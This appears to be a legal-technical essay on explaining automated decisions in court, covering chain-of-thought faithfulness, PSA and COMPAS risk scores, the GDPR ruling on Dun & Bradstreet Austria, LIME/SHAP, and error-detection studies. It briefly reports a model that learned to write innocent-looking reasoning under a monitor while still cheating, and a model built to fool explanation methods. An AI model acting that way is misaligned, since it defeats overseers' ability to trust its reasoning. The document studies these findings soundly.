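Barez and colleagues make the fullest case against treating a chain of thought as an explanation. They consider a chain faithful only if its steps are sound, the steps caused the answer, and the chain discloses everything relevant that influenced the answer. The second requirement means that replacing a step with its opposite would change the result. The account of carrying the one is sound but fails this requirement, and a chain that doesn't disclose that the answer followed the client's figure fails the third.

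They argue that part of the problem is built into these models. A language model does many things in parallel, but a written argument presents them one at a time, so the text can describe at most part of what happened. A model may also have several independent ways of reaching the same answer. For example, it might know that the square root of 144 is 12 and also be able to compute it, so deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" makes no difference. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tried such changes, cutting chains of steps short and inserting mistakes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarizes their results as showing that models could still reach the correct answer.

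Barez and colleagues also describe silent corrections. A model may write that the long side of a right triangle is 16, when it should be 13, and use 13 a few lines later without comment. This is probably the most useful example for a checker. A wrong line means the proof has failed, even if the total is right, and she should redo the sum from that line on.

Training can also make the prose less reliable. In a study by Baker and colleagues that the paper cites, a monitor read the model's reasoning during training, and its verdict affected the model's reward. The model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while still cheating on its tasks. Similarly, if a company rewards a legal chatbot for reasoning that reads as fair, the chatbot may learn to write such reasoning even when its answers are unfair.

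Zaman and Srivastava reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint experiments do not distinguish unfaithful chains from incomplete ones. Any short account of a complicated process leaves something out, and a chain that omits a hint may still describe the rest of the reasoning correctly. They applied other tests to chains that had failed the hint test, and many passed, including more than half in some models. The models also mentioned the hint much more often when allowed more computation.

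This criticism of the word "unfaithful" is fair, but it does little to help a litigant. If a model lowered her damages because of something in her file and left that out of its written steps, she has been misled, whether researchers call the chain unfaithful or incomplete. The reply does show that researchers have not agreed on how to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a model trained to do better on one test of faithfulness may not do better on others. A vendor who advertises "faithful reasoning" should therefore have to name the test. Even the hint test may be becoming less useful, since Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used the planted clues much less often than its predecessors, which left fewer cases to score.

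Some researchers think it often doesn't matter whether a model's explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues, who disagree, illustrate this view with a legal example in which a model finds relevant precedents by a shortcut but explains them through standard legal principles. A lawyer can still use the explanation to judge whether the precedents are relevant, even though it doesn't describe how the model found them.

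Barez and colleagues don't object to using the steps as a proof in this way. They list expert verification among the benefits of a written chain and recommend that people continue to use chains to communicate. They object to treating the text as an account of how the model works, which even researchers do. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought presented the chains as a way to interpret the model. The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, at least for a judge who only wants to know whether $18,325.48 is the right amount.

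### Summaries of hidden reasoning

The steps that a user sees may be only a summary of the model's chain of thought. OpenAI has shown users summaries since it released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and Anthropic and Google also provide them for many of their models. A language model usually writes the summary too, so the summary can introduce its own omissions and mistakes.

Suppose that in its hidden reasoning, the model first calculates interest using a 360-day year, then a 365-day year, and chooses the second because the total looks more familiar. The summary might read "calculated simple interest using a 365-day year". This is accurate, but the reader would not learn that the model had tried another method or that it had no legal reason for its choice.

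The explanation in the final answer can also differ from the hidden reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the two differ in faithfulness in open-weight models, which researchers can download and study. *Lie to Me* cites earlier work suggesting that the hidden reasoning may be more faithful. An expert who has only the final answer may therefore have the less informative part. She should state whether she saved the raw reasoning, a summary or only the final answer, and the other side should ask if she doesn't.

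How much anyone can learn from the reasoning also depends on the model. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well an observer can tell from a model's reasoning what the model is doing. *Lie to Me* describes earlier work which found that monitorability varies sharply between model families, and that a model can appear faithful but still be hard to monitor because its reasoning leaves out key factors. Findings about one model's monitorability may therefore not hold for another.

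None of this affects a proof. If a summary contains every input and intermediate value, a clerk can check it like any other calculation. If any are missing, she can ask the party to supply them, and it doesn't matter whether the chatbot or a bookkeeper writes them.

Asking the company how the model really reached its answer is unlikely to help. Anthropic writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that its developers don't understand how models do most of what they do. A vendor's witness could explain how the company trained and tested the model, but probably not why the model chose 360 on a particular occasion.

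### What a judge can do with the steps

Suppose an injury kept a woman from working for three years, and her expert submits a chatbot's calculation that she lost $107,100 in earnings.

| Line in the chatbot's answer | What the judge can do with it |
|---|---|
| The claimant earned $42,000 a year | Compare it with her tax returns |
| She was out of work for three years | Compare it with the medical report and her employment records |
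| 42,000 × 3 = 126,000 | Recompute it |
| Deduct 15 percent, because people in her industry often leave their jobs | Ask for statistics on her industry, and for a legal basis for the deduction |
| 126,000 × 0.85 = 107,100 | Recompute it |
| The deduction does not reflect her sex or family situation | Disregard it |

The arithmetic is correct, and the judge can check it in a minute. The two facts about the claimant are in the record. But none of the earlier steps explains why her award is reduced by 15 percent, or $18,900, rather than by 5 or 25 percent, even though the reduction is presented as a step in the calculation. If the expert can support the percentage from another source, the court can use that source. Otherwise the judge should leave the reduction out, because the percentage came only from a chatbot.

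The last line is only testimony. If the file mentions that the claimant has two small children, the model may have made a larger deduction because of them, and the experiments with hints give no reason to expect that it would write this down. The judge should not treat the presence or absence of this line as evidence of whether the deduction was biased.

The same caution applies to a factor the answer doesn't mention, such as a promotion the claimant had been offered. The model may have left the promotion out, or the 15 percent may already account for it. The judge can't tell which from the prose, so she should decide for herself whether the promotion belongs in the calculation and give it its own line.

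Sometimes the reasoning contains a damaging remark, such as that mothers tend to leave their jobs. That would be a good reason to question the expert and test the model, but it wouldn't prove that the remark affected the number, just as the description of carrying doesn't prove that the model carried.

If bias matters to the case, an expert can test for it by submitting the same file many times, changing only the claimant's sex or the mention of children, and comparing the deductions. If the average deduction over 200 runs of each version of the file were 12 percent for a father and 19 percent for a mother, that difference would be far better evidence than anything the model wrote about its reasons. The expert would need to use the same model version and settings as the original calculation, and many runs, because the deduction may vary by chance.

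A judge also can't infer much about how the chatbot will treat the next claimant from a good set of steps in this case. It may deduct 15 percent here and 30 percent in a similar case next month, and explain each figure equally sensibly. A judge who has checked the first calculation therefore still has to check every line of the second.

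## When every step is visible and the result is still unexplained

A chatbot's written steps may not match what the model did. A complete and accurate record of every operation would solve that problem, but a judge might still not know why the software gave its result. A language model's record would be too long for her to read in her lifetime. Even with a points table, where she can add up the score in a minute, she might not know why one fact earns three points and another earns one.

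### A points table

Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when deciding whether and how to release an arrested person before trial. It uses nine factors, such as age and past convictions, to estimate how likely the person is to miss a hearing, be arrested again or be arrested for a violent offence.

In an invented case, police arrest a 22-year-old man for shoplifting while he is awaiting trial on another charge. He has one misdemeanor conviction and missed a hearing last year. He has no felony or violent convictions and has never served a jail or prison sentence. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) lists the points for each factor, which give him these scores.

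| Fact | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 years old | not used | 2 | not used |
| Pending charge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | not used |
| All other factors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 of 7 | 7 of 13 | 2 of 7 |
| Result | Group 4 of 6 | Group 5 of 6 | No flag |

Suppose a clerical mistake left the charge listed as pending, though a court had dismissed it a month before the arrest. His lawyer can cross out that row. His total for a missed hearing falls to 3, which still puts him in Group 4. His total for a new arrest falls from 7 to 4, which moves him from Group 5 to Group 3. Without an expert's help, she can show the judge exactly how the mistake changed his totals.

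She can do this because the points are public and because APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) tell courts to include the results for all nine factors in every report. (APPR, the organization that supports the tool, also strictly prohibits officials from calculating the scores by hand, to avoid human error. That doesn't stop a lawyer from checking them by hand.)

The trace does not show why a pending charge is worth three points and a felony conviction only one. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the points reflect how strongly each factor is related to the outcome. APPR's *Why It Matters* explains that the developers used about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions. Someone who doubts the three points therefore has to examine those cases.

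The points may be wrong for this place even if they were right for those 300. Lovins and Magnuson, who tested the tool for Multnomah County, Oregon, warn that such statistical relationships do not automatically transfer from one jurisdiction to another. In Pennington County, South Dakota, Policy Research checked the scores against 4,570 cases and found that the scores for missed hearings did not separate people at higher risk from people at lower risk. The scores for new arrests did somewhat better. Both worked better for white people than for Native Americans.

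Results elsewhere are mixed. In *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, Severson and Ferguson used 22,387 felony cases from New Mexico and reported AUC values between 0.58 and 0.69. AUC is the probability that the tool gives a randomly chosen defendant who missed a hearing a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not, counting ties as half. A coin toss would get 0.5. A list of local studies in NAPSA's *Pretrial Assessments* (2024) records racial bias or disparities for the PSA in San Francisco but none in Houston or Bernalillo County.

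A judge in Pennington County could therefore receive a flawless trace of a score that is nearly useless there. Multnomah County has already acted on a similar problem with the violence flag, which is simple enough to trace by hand. Other places had found that the flag was unreliable and marked too many people as dangerous, so the county decided to calculate it for testing but leave it out of the reports that judges see.

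Lovins and Magnuson stress that the tool predicts patterns among groups of people and does not give a probability for an individual. Placing this man in Group 5 means that he resembles people who were arrested again more often than those in Group 4. Judges in Multnomah County use the groups only to decide how closely to monitor someone they release, which seems a sensible use for evidence of this strength.

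### COMPAS and the missing weights

With COMPAS, a risk assessment made by the company Northpointe, a defendant gets the facts and the scores but not the points given for each fact, because Northpointe treats the weights as a trade secret.

Prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited these ratings, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

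In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a score whose weights were secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument. It noted that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record listed in his report, such as the number of previous arrests (12). He could also argue that other information showed the scores to be wrong.

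The case of Glenn Rodríguez suggests that this is not enough. In 2016, a New York parole board refused to release him because of a high COMPAS score, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reports in her New York Times opinion article *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017) that he found a mistake in one of the inputs. Because he did not know that input's weight, he could not explain how the mistake had affected his score or persuade anyone to correct it. He had to argue for parole despite the score, and was granted it in 2017.

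A person who can check only the inputs can prove that a score is wrong but not that it is too high. Rodríguez checked the answers on his form, as the Wisconsin court said a defendant could, and found a wrong one, but he had no way to show that it mattered. In the invented PSA case, the lawyer needed to know the number 3 as well as the mistake.

The court did restrict the use of COMPAS. Judges may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). Each report must warn the judge that the weights are secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin, that some studies question whether it rates too many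 minority offenders as high risk, and that it needs regular updating.

These warnings are accurate, but they don't help a judge decide how much weight to give a score of 8 out of 10. She might ignore it or discount it slightly, and the report gives her no basis for choosing. Requiring the judge to give independent reasons is more useful, because an appeal court can at least review those. It also raises the question of what the score adds. The judge in Loomis's case later said he would have imposed the same sentence without it.

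The justices themselves had trouble getting information. Northpointe asked to file a brief, but the court refused, with Justice Abrahamson dissenting. In her concurring opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, she wanted trial judges to put more about the tool on the record so that appeal courts would have something meaningful to review.

Secrecy can mislead a tool's critics too. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the formula. They found that the score did not seem to change with age in a straight line, although ProPublica's analysis had assumed it did. Once they allowed for a curve, the data no longer showed that COMPAS necessarily depended on race. That doesn't clear COMPAS of bias, since the reconstruction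 is partly guesswork. With access to the formula, the two sides could have settled at least this question quickly.

If Northpointe published its weights, Loomis, like the shoplifter, could calculate how much each of the 12 arrests had raised his risk score. He would still need a study of Wisconsin offenders to learn whether those increases were justified.

### A fitted formula and one changed input

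A points table uses small whole numbers so people can add them up. Many credit and risk scores come from a logistic regression, which uses finer weights and turns the total into a probability. Software fits those weights to past cases, as it did for the house valuation formula in the first section.

Suppose a credit agency estimates the chance that a phone customer will stop paying. Its invented formula has two lines:

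z = −1.0 + 0.8 × missed payments − 0.2 × years at current address − 0.3 × monthly income in thousands of euros

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The second line converts any total z into a number between 0 and 1. The phone company refuses anyone with a probability above 50 percent.

A customer has missed three payments, has lived at her address for one year and earns €2,000 a month. The trace of her score is short.

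1. Her missed payments add 0.8 × 3 = 2.4.
2. Her address subtracts 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.
3. Her income subtracts 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.
4. The total is z = −1.0 + 2.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.6.
5. The probability is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6)) = 1 / 1.549 = 64.6 percent, so the company refuses her.

If only the number of missed payments changes, from three to two, z is −0.2 and the probability is 45.0 percent. The company could therefore tell her that she would have got the contract with one fewer missed payment. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the result to change.

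It is much easier to use than the five lines above. If she knows that the third "missed" payment was a bank error, she can see at once that the error determined the result. She doesn't need to know what e is, or even to see the formula.

But the trace can reveal mistakes that the counterfactual doesn't. If a programmer typed 0.02 for the address weight instead of 0.2, a reader of the trace could catch the error by comparing that line with the agency's documentation. The counterfactual would come from the same faulty program and would look as convincing as if the weight were correct.

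More than one counterfactual is true. Five years at her address instead of one would also have brought the probability down to 45.0 percent, and so would an income of about €4,700. A company that would rather not discuss how it treats people who move often can mention only the missed payments. A lawyer should therefore ask for the effect of changing each input, and of changing several together when they interact.

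Some counterfactuals describe changes that the person cannot make. The shoplifter's total for a new arrest would be two points lower if he had been 23. ProPublica reports that a new Louisiana law lets a risk tool called TIGER block early release for thousands of prisoners. The tool relies on factors they cannot change and ignores their efforts to rehabilitate themselves. A prisoner cannot act on being told that he would have qualified with a different past, though a lawyer who wants to challenge the law may find this very useful.

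The trace and the counterfactual do not explain why a missed payment has a weight of 0.8. To explain that, someone would have to examine how the weights were fitted. The address weight means only that past customers who had moved recently defaulted more often, not that staying at one address makes people pay their bills.

### A hundred billion steps for one token

Calculating the customer's score takes about a dozen operations. A large language model can use 49 billion of its weights to produce a single token. Each weight requires roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so one token takes about 98 billion operations, plus some more to relate the words to each other.

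In principle, a computer could log every step. Someone who read one step per second without stopping would need about 3,100 years to finish the log for one token, and over 1.5 million years for an answer of 500 tokens.

A computer can search a long log, but the lines in the network's log would also be hard to interpret. Each line in the customer's trace has a name, such as "missed payments", which a lawyer can compare with a bank statement or a statute. A line in the network's log would read something like "multiply 0.0132 by −0.417 and add the result to the running total". A lawyer would have no document to check the weight −0.417 against, and the model uses the same weight in answers about contracts, recipes and football. A judge could confirm that the multiplication in any line was correct and be no closer to knowing why the model proposed €27,500.

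With the log, the weights and the same software, an expert could still rerun the steps and show that this model produced this token from this prompt, or that someone had altered the output. Much like the cryptographic proofs described earlier, this would prove where the output came from, but not why the model produced it. Neither circuit tracing nor the model's own account can yet be trusted to explain that.

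For the points table and the regression, the missing reason is in the data behind the weights, and an expert with that data can look for it. But the network's individual steps mean nothing to a reader, and even someone with all the training data could not say which part of it led to the figure.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has had to decide what a person must receive when an automated assessment goes against her. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy.

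The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. D&B told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. It also gave her a score, which oddly showed very good credit standing. In 2019 an Austrian court held that this was not enough, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that D&B had already met its obligations.

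CK went to a court in Vienna, which asked an expert what D&B should hand over. The expert's minimum list was close to a trace. It included her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. So that she could check this, D&B would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

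In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the CJEU held that a person has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually applied to her data to reach a result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. A company also can't refuse to explain its calculation on the ground that it is too complicated.

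The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A comment by the Swiss banking law centre CDBF, *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm, but must explain*, welcomes this suggestion and links it to a 2018 article in which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations as a way to inform people "without opening the black box".

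The judges were deciding what a customer must receive to understand and contest a decision. A court that has to find out whether the explanation is true has a different need, so the ruling doesn't mean that courts can do without traces. In CK's case, D&B's account, with its equal weights and good score, was quite easy to understand, but it did not fit the refusal. The judges said that D&B would have to explain how it had reached the result actually used against her. Someone will have to compare that explanation with the calculation, and the expert's list remains a good starting point for doing so.

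The ruling makes such a comparison possible even when the formula is secret. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The judges held that EU law does not allow a national law to settle the matter in advance, as an Austrian provision did by normally denying access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

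In practice, the customer may still not see the weights. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an academic comment on the case, makes this point but describes disclosure to an authority as a first step. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *CJEU Issues Judgment On Balancing The Right Of Access* (2025), expects more work for the authorities and further disputes about when and how companies must submit their trade secrets. The ruling also left the Vienna court to decide exactly what D&B had to tell CK.

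The right applies only to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the CJEU held that a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The GDPR does not cover criminal sentencing, for which the EU has a separate directive, so a defendant in Loomis's position in the EU could not simply rely on CK's case. CDBF thinks the ruling in CK's case may still guide courts when they interpret the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act.

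### Feature scores that depend on the comparison

A counterfactual describes one change at a time. For complex models, companies often prefer a list that divides the result among the inputs, such as "missed payments 55 percent, address 34 percent, income 10 percent". Software generates these lists after the model has produced its result, so researchers call them post-hoc explanations. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP.

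LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of a case and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, in which copies closer to the original count more. The formula's weights are the explanation. Someone has to choose how similar a copy must be to count. Because the software alters the copies at random, two runs on the same case can give different weights.

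SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, uses a method from game theory for dividing a shared profit among partners. It starts from a reference, such as the average customer, and replaces the reference values with the person's own, one input at a time. An input's effect on the result can depend on the order of replacement, so SHAP averages that effect over all possible orders. These averages add up exactly to the difference between the person's result and the reference result.

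For a formula that only adds, such as z above, each contribution is the weight times the difference between the person's value and the reference value, so it depends on the reference. Suppose the agency compares the woman with its average customer, who has missed one payment, has lived at the same address for six years and earns €3,000. It could also compare her with the average customer who has had payment problems, who has missed three payments, has lived at the same address for five years and earns €2,500.

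| Input | Her value | Contribution compared with all customers | Contribution compared with customers who had payment problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 0.8 × (3 − 1) = 1.6 | 0.8 × (3 − 3) = 0 |
| Years at address | 1 | −0.2 × (1 − 6) = 1.0 | −0.2 × (1 − 5) = 0.8 |
| Income in thousands | 2 | −0.3 × (2 − 3) = 0.3 | −0.3 × (2 − 2.5) = 0.15 |
| Total | | 2.9 | 0.95 |

In the first comparison, missed payments are the main reason for her high score. In the second, they contribute nothing and the main reason is her address. The formula, her data and her probability of 64.6 percent are the same in both, and neither calculation contains a mistake. If she sues the agency for penalizing people who move often, its lawyers will prefer the first comparison.

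Bordt, Finck and colleagues made this argument in general form in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). Post-hoc explanation methods work reasonably well when a developer is looking for faults in her own model, because she has no reason to fool herself. In a dispute, the company giving the explanation has a stake in how the explanation looks, and also chooses the method, the settings and the reference data. The other side can't show that the company chose wrongly, because there is no agreed correct explanation to compare with the company's.

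A company could go further and deceive the method. In 2020 Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a model that decided by race when it received real data. LIME and many versions of SHAP test a model on artificial cases, which often look slightly unnatural, so the researchers trained their model to recognize these cases and use a harmless factor for them. The explanations then often pointed to the harmless factor. One of their tests used the data on Florida defendants that ProPublica had collected to study COMPAS.

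Feature scores can still be useful to a court. If an expert who can run the model finds that address ranks near the top with every reasonable reference, that is decent evidence that address matters. But a court should trust a single chart from the company that made the decision about as much as it would trust a summary of the facts from the company's lawyer. A judge should ask what reference the chart compares the person with and who chose it, and let the other side run the method with a different one.

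### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who led the COMPAS reconstruction, thinks courts should not have to rely on such charts. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she points out that a post-hoc explanation is a simpler model of the original model. If it always matched the original, nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches 90 percent of the time is wrong about one case in ten, possibly including the one before the court.

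Her alternative is a model that people can read in full. As an example, she gives a set of rules that a computer found in the Florida data:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

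According to Rudin, these rules are about as accurate on that data as COMPAS, which uses a questionnaire of over a hundred items.

Apply them to the 22-year-old shoplifter. He has one conviction and one pending charge. If only the conviction counts as a prior offence, the rules predict no arrest. If the pending charge counts too, rule 2 applies and they predict one. His lawyer can find that question in ten seconds and argue about it. The first rule also openly uses sex, which a court might consider unlawful. (Loomis objected to COMPAS's use of gender as well, but the Wisconsin court accepted it because it made the scores more accurate.)

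Most evidence suggests that simple models can predict crime from a table of facts as accurately as complex ones, contrary to the usual objection. In 2018 Dressel and Farid found that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was right about 67 percent of the time on the Florida data, compared with about 65 percent for COMPAS. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020), which Rudin co-wrote, tested models on data from Florida and Kentucky. Several readable models predicted as well as the complex ones and better than either COMPAS or the PSA. The study also found that developers should fit models separately for each place, which is consistent with the PSA's uneven results.

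Broader comparisons support her too. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) tested seven readable methods against seven common machine-learning methods on 20 sets of tabular data and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. Their readable models use a separate curve for each input, though, and a judge would find a page of curves harder to follow than four rules.

The evidence is much weaker for data that doesn't come in tables. Nobody has built a readable model that comes close to a large language model at transcribing a recording or summarizing a file of witness statements. Rudin's argument therefore applies better to risk scores, credit scores and house valuations than to chatbots. A chatbot can at least leave the calculation to a readable program, as in the tax experiments.

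Zachary Lipton, another computer scientist, has questioned whether "simple" kinds of model deserve their reputation for being easy to understand. A formula that adds up thousands of inputs is no easier to understand as a whole than a small neural network. He is right that the label proves little. A vendor who promises an "interpretable" model should be able to fit it on a page that a lawyer can use to score a case.

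A readable model can also make a choice look less arbitrary than it was. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) looked for simple formulas that were nearly as accurate as the best one on the COMPAS data. One that was only 1 percent less accurate gave the opposite prediction for over 17 percent of people. Someone in that 17 percent could follow every step of the formula used, but their prediction would still depend partly on the developer's choice between two almost equally accurate models.

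This seems to be a reason to ask for more than one readable model, not to go back to secret ones. If several good models give the same prediction for a person, that prediction at least doesn't depend on which one the developers happened to build. If their predictions differ, the judge should know that before she relies on any of them.

Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when a readable model performs equally well. Her milder rule, which a court could apply without new legislation, is that anyone who introduces a black box should report how accurate a readable model is on the same task. If a vendor's secret score is right 67 percent of the time and a four-line rule is right 66 percent of the time, it is hard to see why a defendant should give up the chance to check his score for one point of accuracy. If the gap is 20 points, the vendor has a real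 argument, and the court can turn to validation on local cases. A vendor who has never tried a readable model can't tell the court how large the gap is.

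## Whether people find more errors when they see the steps

The arguments for readable models and for traces both depend on people being more likely to notice a wrong figure when they can see how software reached it. Researchers have tested this with apartment prices, mazes, school mathematics and moral dilemmas. Visible steps helped in some experiments, made no difference in others, and in one well-known series made people worse at correcting a large mistake.

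### A price formula in plain view

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a model, a simple formula fitted to past sales. Some of these participants saw only the apartment's details and the model's price. Others also saw the formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Both groups saw the same apartments and predicted prices.

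The most revealing test used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula priced it much too high because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The researchers got the same result when they scaled the prices down to ordinary American levels. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model made better estimates than people with one.

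The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd layout, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those participants corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a clear difference. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the formula again did worse.

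The formula's arithmetic was correct, but the formula didn't fit this apartment. A judge who saw the weights behind the Castricum valuation could likewise overlook the possible earthquake damage.

When the model had only two inputs, seeing its formula clearly helped people predict what price it would give. The researchers had used the formula the same way, choosing the odd apartments because they could see how much it added for a bathroom. A lawyer looking for cases where a model fails can do the same, but someone who only wants a price may not think of it.

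### When checking is easier than doing the task

People often accept a computer's answer when it is wrong, which researchers call overreliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that people do this partly because checking takes too much effort. They tested the idea in five studies with 731 participants, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong one time in five. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

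In small and medium mazes, seeing the drawn route made no clear difference. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. Checking the route saves little work in a small maze, but a large maze takes a long time to solve, and following a line until it crosses a wall is fairly quick.

The way the researchers presented the route also mattered. Writing it beside the maze as a list of directions ("left, up, right") helped no more than showing no route. In a small follow-up, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

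A long tax calculation is like the large maze, because redoing it takes hours while checking a line against a document may take seconds. But if the trace gives only a reference such as "see exhibit 14, page 212", it is closer to the written directions, because the information is available but a busy reader may never look it up.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation helps someone decide whether to accept an answer only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer. Fok and Weld consider it largely irrelevant to that decision whether the explanation faithfully describes the software's reasoning.

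Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 clearly showed that result. Those 24 included tasks about pretrial detention and reoffending, in which people saw a list of the factors that had most influenced the prediction. The split is suspiciously neat, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results had been published. Still, their argument fits the maze studies well.

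A weaker standard of success than theirs can be misleading. Suppose people working alone are right in 70 cases out of 100 and the AI is right in 90. An explanation that persuades people to accept every answer would raise their score to 90, even though they would catch none of the AI's ten errors, which are the cases a court should care about most.

If the argument is right, traces are probably also more useful for some figures than for others. A clerk can verify an overtime debt by comparing each line with a timesheet or the pay rule. She can also verify the addition in a risk score, but no document shows whether the defendant will be arrested again.

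### Finding errors in a language model's steps

A chatbot's written steps can reveal a wrong answer even if they don't faithfully describe how the model reached it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often people find mistakes in such steps. They gave each of 125 university students ten solutions to school mathematics problems. One problem was to find the floor area of a bathroom ten 6-inch tiles wide and twenty long (50 square feet). Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, and the students had no time limit.

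One group read the steps as ordinary text. Three others used interactive layouts, with the problem and a summary of its numbers on the left and the solution on the right. Each quantity had the same colour on both sides, so a student could see where a number in the solution came from.

| Layout | Students found the faulty step |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 66.1% |
| Coloured text, one step at a time | 79.3% |
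| Lines resembling program code | 80.1% |
| Diagram connecting the quantities | 85.2% |

Students reading ordinary text missed about a third of the faulty steps, although the mathematics was far below their level. So if an opposing lawyer finds no mistake in a chatbot's damages calculation, that is weak evidence that there isn't one.

The students also judged whether each solution was right or wrong, and were correct 73.5 percent of the time with ordinary text and between 80.6 and 85.6 percent with the other layouts. But a student who marked all ten solutions wrong would have scored 90 percent, so how often students found the faulty step is a better measure. The paper prints the same test statistic for three different outcomes, which is probably a copying mistake, but the separate comparisons between each new layout and ordinary text still favour the new layouts. Each new layout changed several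 things, so nobody can tell whether the colours, the summary or the split screen helped most.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of organizing a model's reasoning. The researchers recruited 50 participants in university classes, who checked solutions to arithmetic problems, factual questions or logic puzzles. Some solutions contained a planted error and others were correct, so the researchers could also count false alarms, or errors reported in correct solutions.

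| How the model organized its answer | Found the faulty step | False alarms | Overall favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps in order | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A series of smaller questions | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer, without worked steps | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A general template, then its application | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

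People's preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, was among the worst for finding errors. Participants most often said the series of smaller questions was best for locating an error, but it produced the most false alarms.

The study is small, and the differences may be partly chance. A result of 95.5 percent corresponds to 21 correct answers out of 22, so one more mistake would lower it by almost five points. Each participant also saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, and a correct version could reveal the error in another. The direct answer is also a poor comparison because, as the researchers acknowledge, their method needs steps in which to locate an error. Zhou and colleagues had no group that saw only an answer. So neither study shows how many more errors people catch with steps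 than without them.

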